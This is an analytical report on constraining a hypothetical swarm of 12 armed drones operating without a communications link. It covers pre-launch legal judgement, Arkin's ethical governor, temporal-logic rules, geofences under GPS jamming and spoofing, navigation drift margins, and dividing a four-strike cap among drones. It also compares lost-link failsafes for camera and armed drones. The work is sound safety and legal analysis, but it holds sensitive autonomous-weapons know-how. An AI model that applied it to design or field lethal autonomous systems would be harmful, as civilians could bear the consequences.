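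The drones' software can enforce the cap of four engagements, but it can't determine whether the four strikes may be legally assessed together. The ICRC accepts that an attacker may assess the military advantage of several strikes together if they form one concerted attack, such as strikes on the radars of a single air-defence system. Otherwise the attacker has to justify the harm from each strike separately. A commander may have an argument for assessing strikes on four vehicles together if they are all guarding one bridge, but not if the vehicles are unrelated.

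### Making the judgement before launch

The usual answer is that a human makes these judgements before launch and the drones enforce the conditions those judgements depend on. In the example, the commander studies recent surveillance, finds no civilians in the rectangle and concludes that even the worst four attacks the limits allow would all be lawful. The limits then keep the drones within the situation the commander assessed.

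This fits the way armies already plan attacks. Mark Roorda, a Dutch marine and lawyer, makes that case in *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume edited by Williams and Scharre. According to its preface, he argues that each stage of NATO's targeting process includes the necessary human decisions before anyone deploys a system. *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun 2024) reports that experts convened by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI in January 2024 also seemed to agree that targeting decisions lie with humans. They disagreed widely about which limits follow from that, including which targets and surroundings are acceptable.

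The limits must reflect a real judgement, and whether they do depends partly on how the crew enters them. Kayser and Pletsch (2023), in *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, observe that some existing weapons make the user set limits for each mission, while others offer preset modes. Setting the limits each time forces the user to think about what the mission needs. If "3 by 2 kilometres, 20 minutes" were a preset, the crew could select it without checking the ground, and the drones would still operate within it.

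The ICRC's standard for this judgement is that the commander must be satisfied about every possible strike, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time during the mission, and must allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. At 20 metres a second, a drone crosses the example's rectangle from corner to corner in about three minutes. Over 20 minutes, a vehicle anywhere in the rectangle might meet a drone at almost any moment, so the commander can't assess only the two or three places where the enemy is most likely to be.

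Conditions can change after launch. Suppose a family drives into the rectangle in the eighth minute and stops beside an armoured vehicle. Attacking that vehicle would break none of the four limits. The commander's judgement relied on there being no civilians in the area, but the mission file has no limit for this because the drones can enforce only what they can measure, and they cannot reliably check whether civilians are present.

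The rectangle is also much smaller than the area the commander needs to know about. A car at 60 kilometres an hour covers 20 kilometres in 20 minutes, so traffic on any road within 20 kilometres could matter by the end of the mission. Cutting the mission to five minutes would reduce that distance to five kilometres. A short time limit therefore reduces both the number of things the drones can do and what the commander has to foresee.

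Sari has a deeper objection, which would apply even if nothing changed after launch. The duty to verify concerns the particular object that the weapon will hit. Sari divides the duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target legally and confirming that the object about to be attacked is the one that was assessed. Before launch, a commander can determine that a certain class of armoured vehicle is a lawful target, but not whether the object in front of a particular drone is such a vehicle or a lorry. So nobody can complete the duty at launch, and in Sari's view the proportionality rule does not apply until there is a specific target.

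The ICRC, by contrast, dates the start of each attack from the moment a human activates the weapon, since that is the last point at which a human can assess anything. To deal with changing conditions, it proposes narrowing the mission until few outcomes remain possible, in particular by using such weapons only where there are no civilians. But it says that instructions given in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own, and that the commander may still have to choose a weapon that a human can stop.

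Another reply is that the law requires feasible effort, not a perfect result. Sari agrees, and accepts that humans and machines can share the work of verification. How well this works depends on the weapon. The Harpy confirms a radar by the emission that defines the category. A camera-based recogniser relies on learned features that only tend to go with armoured vehicles, so meeting the legal duty depends more on how well the training worked. Sari also cites the lawyer Daniele Amoroso's narrower view that settling proportionality in advance is adequate only for weapons that carry out planned strikes and cannot loiter. The 12 drones would fail that condition because they spend up to 20 minutes searching.

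The judgement before launch looks defensible if it covers empty ground for a few minutes, but very hard to defend if it covers a town. Whether it is defensible in the example depends mostly on the roads. If Sari is right, the recogniser's test results are legal as well as engineering evidence, because the recogniser completes a verification that the commander can only begin.

### Arkin's ethical governor

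Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to put much more of the law into the machine. In 2009 his team described a program they called an "ethical governor", after the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines running at a safe speed. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that researchers generally credit the team with the first working program of this kind.

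The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. It turns sensor data and mission information into plain statements, such as "the target is inside a permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark", and compares them with a set of constraints. It blocks the attack if any prohibition applies or if no rule of engagement (a military's own orders about when to use force) requires it. Crews can load new rules of engagement for each mission, but changing the constraints that represent the law of war takes special permission with two keys. When the governor blocks an attack, it reports which constraint was responsible.

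In one simulation, an uncrewed aircraft found enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The cemetery was inside a permitted zone, but the governor stopped the attack because the site counted as cultural property. A protected-sites list works here because applying the rule requires only a position and a current map.

The governor's treatment of proportionality was much weaker. The team graded military necessity from one to five and expected collateral damage from none to high, and the program looked up each combination in a table. At necessity level two, the table allowed low damage but not medium damage. The team said these values were hypothetical. In a second simulation, the governor avoided damage to a hospital and an apartment building but allowed an attack that might kill people in a taxi. A table like this can produce a yes or no only because whoever filled it in had already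 weighed necessity against damage, without knowing anything about the battle. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) concluded that no known ethical governor could make the inference that a proportionality assessment requires.

Arkin's team also assumed that the robot could distinguish combatants from civilians accurately enough, and acknowledged that this was a major assumption. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises the question of how anyone could ensure that the robot classifies situations correctly. If it mistakes a wedding for a gathering of soldiers, the governor will apply correct constraints to a misclassified situation.

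Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, objected to the comparison with Watt because a robot's designers and operators have a conflict of interest that did not exist with the steam engine. A mill owner wanted the engine to stay within its limits, but an army may gain from a governor that lets more attacks through, and the army controls the settings. Matthias also thought that the design confused laws, rules of engagement and moral rules, and worried that engineers would settle ethical questions out of public view. The conflict of interest seems the most important of these points for a reviewer, and is a good reason to have somebody outside the unit approve the limits and any means of overriding them.

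Arkin intended humans to keep some role, and argued in a paper for UNODA that a human is "still in the loop" at the highest level, comparing the robot to a soldier who acts only in support of a mission. Arkin, Alan Wagner and Brittany Duncan also built a "responsibility advisor" for use before a mission. Their paper *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* discusses what might follow if operators could override the governor.

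It is unclear what the Pentagon thought of this work. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers submit such projects and get "little or no feedback". A later version monitored interactions between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. A 2015 paper by other researchers, *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, found little earlier work on formally verifying ethical principles in practical autonomous systems. The part of Arkin's design most worth keeping is the separate check that blocks an attack by default and gives a reason, although it can only be as good as the rules and facts that people and sensors supply.

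### Writing a limit so that a machine can check it

Engineers can write rules as permissions, which specify what a drone may do and when, or as prohibitions, which specify what must never happen. In *Policy Support for Autonomous Swarms of Drones*, Cullen, Karafili and colleagues wrote permissions and denials for an unarmed swarm that monitors floods for two allied countries. One rule permits a drone to carry out a task if it belongs to the swarm and the request came from the swarm's lead drone. Another denies the task if the request came from a drone that isn't the lead drone.

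Their scenario also shows that a rule can look precise even though a machine can't apply it as written. The lead drone asks two others to cross a no-fly zone while searching for a crashed aircraft. One country's policy allows this if the zone exists mainly to protect local people and the task is important enough. A drone can't test whether a task is "important enough" unless someone has ranked the tasks in advance. The other country's policy requires approval from one of its own senior officers. A drone can easily check whether it has that approval, but it can't obtain it without a communications link, and it should treat the lack of a reply as a refusal. A reviewer of a swarm with drones from both countries would have to check both sets of rules, because each drone may have different permissions.

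Limits on a mission also involve time, and temporal logic provides a way to write them down. It adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The main rule for the 12 drones could look like this:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(e_i \rightarrow (p_i \in A \;\wedge\; t \le 20 \;\wedge\; v_i \;\wedge\; n < 4)\big)$$

**G** means "at every moment", the arrow means "only if" and ∧ means "and". The symbol *eᵢ* means that drone *i* begins an engagement. When it does, its position *p* must be inside the area *A*, and no more than 20 minutes may have passed since launch. The condition *v* means that the recogniser has reported the permitted class of vehicle with enough confidence, and *n* is the number of engagements the swarm has already begun. In words, no drone may ever begin an engagement unless all four conditions hold. The formula never requires a drone to attack, so a swarm that finds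 nothing and lands has complied with it.

Writing the rule out this way exposes mistakes that are easy to miss in prose. Suppose the swarm has begun three engagements and two drones each begin another at the same instant. For both of them *n* is three, so both comply, but the swarm has now begun five. The army also needs a rule that the whole group's total never exceeds four, and the drones need a way to follow it. A rule that every drone must "eventually" become harmless needs a deadline, because without one a drone always has more time to comply and can never be caught breaking the rule.

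### What the limits take for granted

A correct formula can still fail to protect anyone if its inputs are wrong. Each limit in the example depends on the equipment getting some things right and the commander getting others right.

| Limit | What the equipment must get right | What the commander must get right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 km by 2 km | The position estimate is accurate despite jamming, and every drone has the same boundary | The surveillance and the list of protected sites are current, and an attack near the edge will not harm people outside |
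| 20 minutes | All the clocks run correctly and start from the same moment | Civilians will not arrive in that time, and no ceasefire or surrender will make the attack unlawful |
| One class of armoured vehicle | The recogniser can identify the class in this terrain, light and weather | Every vehicle of that class in the area belongs to the enemy |
| At most 4 engagements | The drones have a shared count, or a division of the four agreed beforehand, and all count a failed attack in the same way | The harm from the worst four attacks would be lawful |

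The assumption about ownership is easy to overlook. Even perfect recognition of a vehicle's type does not establish whose it is, and both armies in Ukraine use tanks of the same Soviet designs. The commander would have to know that no friendly, captured or peacekeeping vehicle of that type could be in the rectangle.

All of this also assumes that the drones influence one another only in ways their designers foresaw. The ICRC doubts that a commander could anticipate the effects of a complex swarm whose behaviour emerges from interactions between its members. It concludes that such a weapon, if it relies on machine learning, would probably be indiscriminate by nature and so unlawful everywhere. That conclusion seems too broad for the 12 drones. If each drone reliably checks its own position and clock, no interaction between them can produce an attack outside the rectangle or after the twentieth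 minute. The ICRC's concern is much stronger inside the rectangle, because the interactions may determine which four vehicles the drones attack, and therefore which people nearby are put at risk.

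## Limiting area, time and number of engagements without a link

A drone without a link must determine its position and the time from its own instruments, so its area and time limits are only as accurate as those instruments. The cap of four engagements poses a different problem because each of the 12 drones can count its own attacks but not those of the other eleven.

### Fences for flying and fences for attacking

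A geofence is a spatial boundary stored on the drone. A keep-in fence encloses the area where the drone may operate, such as the 3-by-2-kilometre rectangle. A keep-out fence surrounds a place the drone must avoid, such as a hospital inside the rectangle. Real boundaries often follow rivers and roads, so the software stores them as polygons. To test whether a point is inside a polygon, the software can extend a straight line from the point in any direction and count the edges it crosses. The point is inside if the count is odd.

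The test relies on the drone's reported position being correct. *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) includes a polygon fence for an autonomous aircraft, written as a short program that takes the position, speed and accuracy reported by the satellite receiver. If the receiver places the drone 300 metres east of its true position, the program will in effect enforce the fence 300 metres too far west.

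An armed drone also needs a limit on where its strikes can land, because the drone can be inside the rectangle while the vehicle in its camera is outside. The vehicle may also drive out during the attack. Suppose a drone starts its final approach 200 metres behind a vehicle that is driving away at 10 metres a second. At 20 metres a second, the drone catches up after 20 seconds, by which time the vehicle has moved 200 metres. If the vehicle started 100 metres inside the boundary, the strike lands 100 metres outside it. The formula for the 12 drones would allow this strike because it checks only the drone's position when an engagement begins. A better rule would also estimate the vehicle's position and keep checking it until impact.

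### Finding the position without satellites

Satellite positioning, such as GPS, is accurate enough for most fences while it works. *BLENDS* (Cohen and Klein, 2026) puts its typical error at 2 to 5 metres. But jamming can block the signals, and an enemy can transmit false ones. A receiver that accepts false signals may compute a wrong position, velocity or time (*Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection*, 2025).

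False positions can look like ordinary drift and pass a simple threshold check, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026). The survey suggests defences such as authenticated signals and cross-checks against motion sensors or cameras. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) finds that comparing the drones' positions with one another does not reveal an error that shifts them all equally.

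Inertial sensors need no outside signal. They measure acceleration and rotation, which software uses to estimate how far the drone has moved from a known start. Small errors accumulate, so a constant, uncorrected acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, puts the estimate 18 metres off after one minute and 7.2 kilometres off after 20. Cohen and Klein withheld satellite positions for ten seconds from recordings of a small quadrotor with cheap sensors. With standard software, the overall error was 3.2 metres on one flight and 5.3 metres on the other, but these figures include the rest of each flight, when satellite positions were available. Their improved method also uses data from after the outage, so it can't help a drone during one.

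Better instruments delay the build-up of position error. *Belief-Driven Quantum Magnetometer Control for GPS-Denied Navigation* (2026) uses recordings from a survey aircraft near Ottawa that carried a navigation-grade inertial system, far better than those a small drone normally carries. The system's position estimate was already between 92 and 2,203 metres off at the start of the test periods.

An airspeed sensor doesn't solve this either, because it measures speed through the air. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026) notes that speed over the ground remains unknown without a separate wind measurement. An unnoticed wind of 5 metres a second would carry a drone 6 kilometres in 20 minutes.

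Most small drones do better by tracking features on the ground from one camera image to the next, a method called visual odometry. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek and colleagues, 2025) provides the best field evidence. It describes the drone that won a German competition that banned satellite positioning and kept drones below 25 metres. The drone combined a camera with inertial sensors and a compass. On flights of 0.8 to 1.4 kilometres, this odometry had a typical error of 8 to 53 metres, or about 0.6 to 4 per cent of the distance flown. The compass was wrong by up to 30 degrees in places. A 30-degree error, left uncorrected for a kilometre, would put a drone about 500 metres off course.

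The team reduced the typical error to between 5 and 11 metres by matching heights from a laser scanner to a stored height map. On two flights where the odometry was already good, the matching increased the error by a metre or two, which is within the uncertainty of the competition's position records. The drone averaged less than 2 metres a second, a tenth of the speed assumed for the 12 drones. Only three of the nine teams managed to fly more than 100 metres autonomously.

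Higher up, a drone can match its camera pictures directly to satellite images. *AeroMap3D* (Deng and Sentis, 2026) tested this on 55 kilometres of flight recordings from Austin, Texas. The average error was 5.88 metres, and 95 per cent of errors were below 11.25 metres. With visual odometry and no map, fewer than half of the estimated positions were within 50 metres of the true position.

The results are excellent, but the test was easier than a mission. The software ran after the flights, a user supplied the starting position, and the researchers generated the motion data by adding errors to satellite positioning data. The image matcher that produced the best figures needs more memory than the Karlskoga drone's computer, a Jetson Orin Nano, has. A smaller matcher fits and takes 130 milliseconds per picture, but it aligned 92.5 per cent of pictures with the map, compared with 99.2 per cent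 for the larger one.

A drone that has lost its position entirely has a harder task. Terlizzi and Fathian (2026), in *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments*, matched the pattern of buildings below a drone to a map of building outlines. The method located the drone to within about 40 metres on all seven test flights when the search radius was 6 or 9 kilometres, but failed on two of them at 12 kilometres.

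These matching methods all depend on recognisable ground. Over open fields, Werner and colleagues' drone relied mostly on odometry. This is legally awkward, because a judgement made before launch is easiest to defend over empty country, where there may be few buildings to match. The map also has to be current. *SASGeo* (2026) reports that season, light and map age can make matching harder, and shelling can put a map out of date very quickly. It proposes that the software withhold doubtful positions, an approach it tested only on synthetic data. When a position is withheld, the fence has to work without a new one.

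### How much ground the safety margin takes

A drone can't stop instantly at a boundary, so it has to start braking while still inside. In outdoor tests that *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes, a fast quadrotor used a backup manoeuvre designed to stop it some distance short of its fence. The margin *m* has to cover the position error *e*, the distance flown before the drone reacts and the distance it needs to brake:

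$$m = e + v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here *v* is the speed, *tᵣ* the reaction time and *a* the braking rate. At 20 metres per second, with a position error of 10 metres, a one-second reaction time and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the margin is 10 + 20 + 40 = 70 metres. If the drone has flown 5 kilometres without satellite navigation and drifted by 2 per cent of that distance, the error is 100 metres and the margin is 160 metres.

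The margin applies on all four sides, so the length and width of a 3,000 by 2,000 metre rectangle each shrink by twice the margin. The two rows for 24 kilometres show what happens if the same drift continues for the whole 20-minute mission.

| Assumed position error | Margin | Area left of 6 km² | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 70 m | 5.32 km² | 11% |
| 100 m (2% of 5 km) | 160 m | 4.50 km² | 25% |
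| 480 m (2% of 24 km) | 540 m | 1.77 km² | 71% |
| 960 m (4% of 24 km) | 1,020 m | None | 100% |

At this speed, a drone flies five kilometres in about four minutes. By the end of the mission, a drone drifting at 2 per cent could be sure of staying inside the boundary only if it kept to the middle 29 per cent of the area, and one drifting at 4 per cent could not be sure anywhere. Werner and colleagues' results range from below the assumed 2 per cent to above it. They are also typical errors over a whole flight, so the peak errors were probably larger. Errors don't always grow in proportion to distance, since some cancel out, but the drift from a constant heading error does, and whoever approves the fence should allow for it.

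When the drone's position is accurate, halving its speed to 10 metres a second cuts the margin from 70 metres to 30, because the braking distance falls to a quarter. With a position error of 100 metres, the same change only reduces the margin from 160 metres to 120. After a few kilometres without satellite positioning, improving navigation matters more than improving the brakes.

The margin around a keep-out fence has to extend outwards. Adding the 160-metre margin to a circle around a hospital increases its radius from 200 to 360 metres and more than triples its area.

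Civil regulators calculate the margin in nearly the same way. FOCA, Switzerland's civil aviation office, allows 3 metres for satellite positioning error, 3 for error in holding position and 1 for map error, then adds reaction and stopping distances. In its worked example, the total is 22.1 metres at 10 metres a second. As a cruder alternative, it suggests ten seconds of flight at cruising speed, which would be 200 metres for the drones here. Where the outer boundary is fixed, FOCA tells operators to subtract the margins inwards from it. A commander should do the same, because the legal judgement covers only the rectangle.

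The calculation changes for other aircraft and for failures. A fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air, and FOCA's formula gives a turning radius of about 71 metres at 20 metres a second with a 30-degree bank. If a quadrotor's motors fail at that speed, 100 metres up, it can't brake and, ignoring air resistance, travels about 90 metres further horizontally before it hits the ground.

A safer design widens the fence's safety margin at a rate taken from flight tests in similar conditions, regardless of the drone's own estimate of its error, and narrows it only after a map match has passed an independent check. Letting the drone shrink the fence as its estimated error grows is sensible if the estimate is accurate. However, according to the digital-twin study, measurements can agree closely with the software's prediction while the actual position is far off.

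Even a good margin leaves some chance of escape. *COR*, the containment requirements for civil drones from the CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, puts the limit on the chance of leaving the permitted volume at less than one in 1,000 per flight hour, or one in 10,000 at the highest level. Twelve drones flying for 20 minutes make four flight hours. At the limit of the lower standard, a drone would escape on about one mission in 250. FOCA assumes that off-the-shelf drones fail once in 100 flight hours unless the operator has better data, which would mean a failure on one mission in 25.

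These rates don't apply directly to a battlefield. FOCA lists the loss of satellite positioning as a failure operators should consider, but the 12 drones normally operate without satellite positioning. An army that wants to quote such a rate has to measure it with satellite signals jammed.

### Clocks, batteries and old information

An ordinary quartz clock that is wrong by 50 parts per million gains or loses 0.06 seconds over 20 minutes, which hardly matters. Larger errors come from how the drone sets and stores the time. If the drone corrects its clock from satellites, false signals can shift its deadline, so the mission timer should count elapsed seconds and ignore such corrections in flight.

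Restarts can also undermine these limits. On one of Werner and colleagues' flights, a faulty Wi-Fi card restarted the onboard computer. If a drone's timer resets when its computer restarts, the drone gets another 20 minutes. It may also lose its record of having already attacked. The drone therefore has to store both the timer and the attack record in memory that survives a restart, and treat its permission as expired if either is missing.

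The 12 drones also need a common deadline. If the crew launches them ten seconds apart and each counts 20 minutes from its own take-off, the last drone's permission expires 110 seconds after the first's. For a limit tied to the time of day, such as a ceasefire at 18:00, each drone's clock must be set correctly as well as run steadily.

If the commander's judgement is valid for only 20 minutes, the last attack has to begin early enough to finish within that time. A final approach of 200 metres takes ten seconds against a parked vehicle and 20 seconds against one driving away, so an attack that begins in the last second will land after the deadline.

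If the timer fails, the battery still limits flight time, but imprecisely. A low battery ended one of Werner and colleagues' flights after 500 seconds and another after 977. Cold, wind and payload affect how long a charge lasts. A drone with enough charge for 30 minutes could fly another 12 kilometres after missing a 20-minute deadline. A smaller battery would reduce that distance, but the drone needs some reserve to return or land safely, so the battery limit will always be looser than the timer.

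The mission file should count the 20 minutes from the last surveillance picture of the rectangle, not from takeoff, because the commander's permission depends on that surveillance. Any delay on the ground then shortens the flight. If the 20 minutes started at takeoff and the picture was already 15 minutes old, it would be 35 minutes old by the end. In that time, a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could have come from 35 kilometres away instead of 20.

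A shorter mission also makes the fence more useful. In five minutes a drone flies 6 kilometres, so a 2 per cent drift requires a margin of 180 metres, which leaves 72 per cent of the rectangle usable. An army that can't improve its navigation can still recover most of the area by shortening the mission.

### Why separated drones cannot share a count

One computer can easily count to four, but drones that can't communicate have no shared count. Suppose jamming has cut the links between all 12 drones, and each finds a vehicle that meets its other conditions. If each drone is programmed to attack unless it receives a report that the limit has been reached, the swarm can make 12 attacks. If each has to wait for confirmation that the limit hasn't been reached, the swarm makes none, even though four would have been allowed.

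Better software can't remove this choice. A drone that receives no messages has the same information whether the others have made no attacks or four, so it has to make the same decision in both cases. If more than four drones would attack without receiving messages, they could all attack in the same mission.

Computer scientists know this as the CAP theorem, which Eric Brewer proposed and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch formalised in 2002. Consistency means that computers sharing data behave as though there were a single up-to-date copy. *Circumventing the CAP Theorem with Open Æthernet* (2026) defines availability as every request to a working computer eventually getting a response. When a fault divides the network, no system can guarantee both. For the swarm, consistency would mean that every drone acts on the true total, and availability would mean that any drone with a valid target can get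 a decision without waiting.

The Æthernet paper argues that people apply the theorem too widely, because the theorem assumes that messages can take any length of time and that silence is ambiguous. Better networks can avoid some of the divisions that occur in ordinary software. But the paper accepts that physical separation remains possible, and a jammed drone is in the situation the theorem assumes.

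Many systems keep working when contact breaks and reconcile their data later. *A Distributed Computing Framework for Satellite Swarms* (2026) lets satellites temporarily hold different data where operations don't need a strict order, because breaks in contact are inevitable. CADRE, a team of Moon robots described in *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon* (2025), makes a similar choice for its shared database. An elected leader keeps the robots coordinated, though out-of-date information may give them a worse plan. The 12 drones could safely share vehicle sightings this way, because two lists of sightings can be merged when contact returns. They couldn't enforce a limit of four attacks this way, because merging their records wouldn't undo a fifth.

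Drones without a link can stay within a shared cap on engagements if the cap is divided among them before launch. Database engineers call this technique escrow, and *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types (CRDTs)* (2018) traces it to a 1986 paper by O'Neil. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015) describes a later version, the Bounded Counter, in which each copy of a database holds a number of rights to reduce a shared total and rejects a reduction once its own rights run out. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) uses the same method for software agents that share a budget, because spending in one part of a divided network limits what another part can spend.

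For the swarm, let *aᵢ* be the number of permissions loaded onto drone *i* and *uᵢ* the number it has used. The cap holds if

$$u_i \le a_i \text{ for every drone, and } \sum_{i=1}^{12} a_i \le 4$$

Each drone then only has to check whether it has any permissions of its own left, not track the swarm's total. If each drone can attack only once, four drones hold one permission each and the other eight hold none, since a fifth permission would allow a fifth attack. A reviewer can check the 12 mission files before launch and add up the permissions, without predicting how the drones will interact. This replaces the condition *n* < 4 in the earlier formula, which two drones could satisfy at the same instant. The drone has to mark its permission as used before the attack begins, so that a restart during the attack can't restore it.

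The drawback of this guarantee is that the swarm will miss some targets. If a single vehicle appears and each of the 12 drones is equally likely to find it, the chance that the finder can attack is one in three. If two of the four drones with permissions crash, the swarm can make at most two attacks, however many vehicles the others find. The eight drones without permissions can still search, but they can't report what they find during jamming.

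The Bounded Counter lets copies transfer rights while they are in contact, and drones could transfer permissions in the same way. A drone would have to delete its permission before sending it, so that a lost message would waste the permission instead of duplicating it, and the receiver would have to reject repeated copies of the message. This can work, but the guarantee then depends on the radio software and its protection against forged messages, so non-transferable permissions are much easier to check.

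Reassigning a drone's permission to attack after a period of silence is unsafe, because the other drones can't tell whether it has crashed or is being jammed. The silent drone may still attack, or may already have done so. Setting an expiry time on its permission prevents a later attack, but a replacement still can't know whether the silent drone has already used that permission.

A majority vote is safer. *DiRAC* (2025) notes that protocols such as Raft, which keep a shared record by agreement, put consistency ahead of availability. If jamming split the swarm into groups of seven and five, the seven could keep approving attacks, provided they counted every earlier approval as used, but the five would have to stop. If all 12 drones were isolated, none could approve an attack. In *Computing on the Fly*, a report on civil drones, Butler, Stewart and colleagues (2026) expect coordination protocols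 for large fleets with intermittent links to take another three to five years of research. Dividing permissions before launch avoids the need for such a protocol.

The four-attack limit depends on the crew handling mission files carefully. If one of the four drones with permission to attack fails its checks, the crew might copy its mission file to a spare. If someone then repairs the first drone and launches it too, the swarm has five permissions. The army can guard against this by loading munitions onto only four of the 12 drones, enough for one attack each, so that the swarm can't make a fifth attack whatever the files allow.

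## Choosing what the drone does when something fails

Loading munitions onto only four of the 12 drones caps the number of attacks, but those four may still lose track of their position, run low on power or come down in a field with the munitions on board. Someone has to decide before launch what the drones will do in each case. An army can reuse much of the failsafe logic that civil drones have had for years, but a response that makes a camera drone safe can leave an armed one very dangerous.

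### How civil drones handle a lost link

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1058* (2020) sorts small civil drones into classes. Untethered drones in classes C1 to C3, which all weigh less than 25 kilograms, need a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link. If that fails, the drone must end its flight in a way that reduces the effect on people in the air and on the ground. The manufacturer can choose how the drone does this but must describe the behaviour in the manual. A drone that continued its task until the battery ran out would not seem to comply.

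Drones in classes C5 and C6 must also give the pilot a way to end the flight that is independent of the autopilot, forces the drone down and stops it flying sideways under power. This protects well against a faulty autopilot but much less against jamming, because an untethered drone normally needs a radio signal to receive the pilot's command. According to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), the American rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight, known as Part 108, were still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

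The flight-control software sets the detailed behaviour. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the manual for a widely used open-source autopilot, ranks the possible responses by severity. From least to most severe, they include a warning, holding position, returning, landing, stopping the motors and "flight termination", which turns off all the controllers and can release a parachute. After most failures, the drone first holds position briefly so that the pilot has time to notice and take over. If two failures trigger different responses, PX4 takes the more severe one. For example, a drone set to return when it loses contact with the pilot's hand controller, and to land when it loses contact with the ground station, will land if it loses both.

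*Advanced Failsafe Configuration* describes stricter options for ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, whose developers wrote them for a competition called the Outback Challenge. These options are designed to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area and crash it deliberately if it might leave, whereas ordinary failsafes are designed to save it. After ten seconds without a signal from the ground station, the aircraft can switch to a stored route, typically circling for a minute and then flying home. The operator can also set it to end the flight immediately by spinning into the ground if it loses satellite positioning as well.

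The drone company DroneUp chose a gentler response to the same two failures. Its drone lands, but the manual warns that it may drift with the wind on the way down and injure people.

### Why landing does not make an armed drone safe

A camera drone is dangerous mainly because it can hit someone, and making it lighter reduces that danger. For example, EU class C1 requires a drone to weigh less than 900 grams or to transfer less than 80 joules to a person's head in a fall. Once the drone is on the ground with its motors off, the danger is practically over.

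An armed drone on the ground is an unexploded munition that a child may pick up or a farmer may drive over, even a month later. Deliberately crashing an unarmed drone into empty land may be a reasonable way to protect other air traffic, but crashing an armed one could set off the charge in a place nobody chose. The UK Government's *Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War* (2023), the text of another CCW protocol, contains voluntary best practices for making munitions more reliable so that fewer remain after a war.

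After a failure, an armed drone needs a decision about its weapon and another about its flight. It is safer to withdraw permission to attack before working out where to fly. A specification with only the rule that the drone "returns home on lost link" omits the weapon decision, which is more important because the drone might still be able to attack something on the way.

### The possible responses and what they assume

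If the drone continues its mission after losing its link, the army may still get the result it wanted, and the enemy can't find the crew by following the drone back. But continuing puts at risk anyone who has entered the area since it was last surveyed. It also relies on everything else on the drone still working and on the commander's judgement about the area still being correct.

Hellander of Scaleout counts continuing a bounded task among the usual failsafes, which is fair for a drone inspecting a pipeline but misleading for an armed one. A failsafe changes the drone's behaviour to make a failure less harmful. An armed drone that continues after losing its link makes the same attack it would have made anyway, and nobody can stop it. The 12 drones work this way, so they have no failsafe for a lost link and depend entirely on their limits. Directive 3000.09 lets a semi-autonomous drone continue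 only against targets that an operator has already selected.

An abort button doesn't fill this gap, because it only works while the operator has a link to the drone. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, studied 24 loitering munitions, which are expendable aircraft that circle over an area and explode on a target. They found that most existing types are advertised as having a two-way link and a way to call off a strike. A buyer also has to ask what the munition does when the link is lost.

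Waiting gives the link a chance to recover. A quadcopter waits by hovering and a fixed-wing drone by circling. Both require a usable position estimate, enough power and manageable wind. A one-minute wait also uses a twentieth of the 20-minute permission. The crew may not know that the drone is waiting, or may wrongly think it is. For example, an aircraft running ArduPilot checks for signals from the ground, and it may still be receiving them after the ground station has stopped receiving signals from the aircraft.

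Returning takes the drone out of the mission area and saves it for another flight. The drone needs a valid position, a known destination and enough battery. PX4 can start the return when the estimated remaining flight time has fallen to the time needed to get back. If the software has no such estimate, this check never triggers and gives no warning, so the crew has to confirm before launch that the estimate exists. A headwind makes the return take longer. At 5 metres a second, it would lengthen the three-minute flight across the example's rectangle to four minutes.

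An armed drone that returns home may fly over people the commander never considered, because the legal judgement covered only the mission area. The crew is also at risk, particularly if several drones return to the same spot at once. Whoever approves the mission should therefore assess the return route and give the drones separate places to land.

Landing requires less of the equipment than returning does. On an autonomous flight that loses its position, PX4 tries to return if it still has a valid global position, lands if it has only a local estimate of its movement, and otherwise just descends. Landing quickly frees the airspace and ends any search for targets. But it puts people underneath and whoever finds the drone at risk, and the enemy may recover an intact munition.

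Self-destruction is meant to prevent that. Jonas Münster, a co-founder of the Danish manufacturer Nordic Wing, told the trade publication Nordic Defence Sector that the company's Raptor 2 attack drone destroys itself in the air if it can't acquire its target, runs low on power, suffers a critical failure or loses its radio link for a prolonged period. Sweden has ordered the Raptor 2 for delivery in the second quarter of 2027. Münster gave no test results, failure rate or figure for "prolonged", so the company's description isn't evidence that the design works.

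If self-destruction works, nobody finds a live munition. But the debris falls on whatever is below, and a drone that has lost its position can't determine whether it is over a forest or a village. The critical failure meant to trigger self-destruction might also disable the mechanism. For example, a drone that loses all power could come down with its munition intact.

Self-deactivation is a useful backup because the battery still drains if a fault stops the self-destruct mechanism. This protects people who find the drone later, but not those who reach it in the first hours. People can't tell by looking whether the munition has become inert, so a clearance team still has to treat it as live.

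### Matching responses to failures

The table gives one possible set of rules for a camera drone and one for an armed drone. "Permission" means permission to attack. Once it is withdrawn, the drone may not attack unless a human issues a new one.

| Current state | Trigger | Camera drone | Armed drone |
|---|---|---|---|
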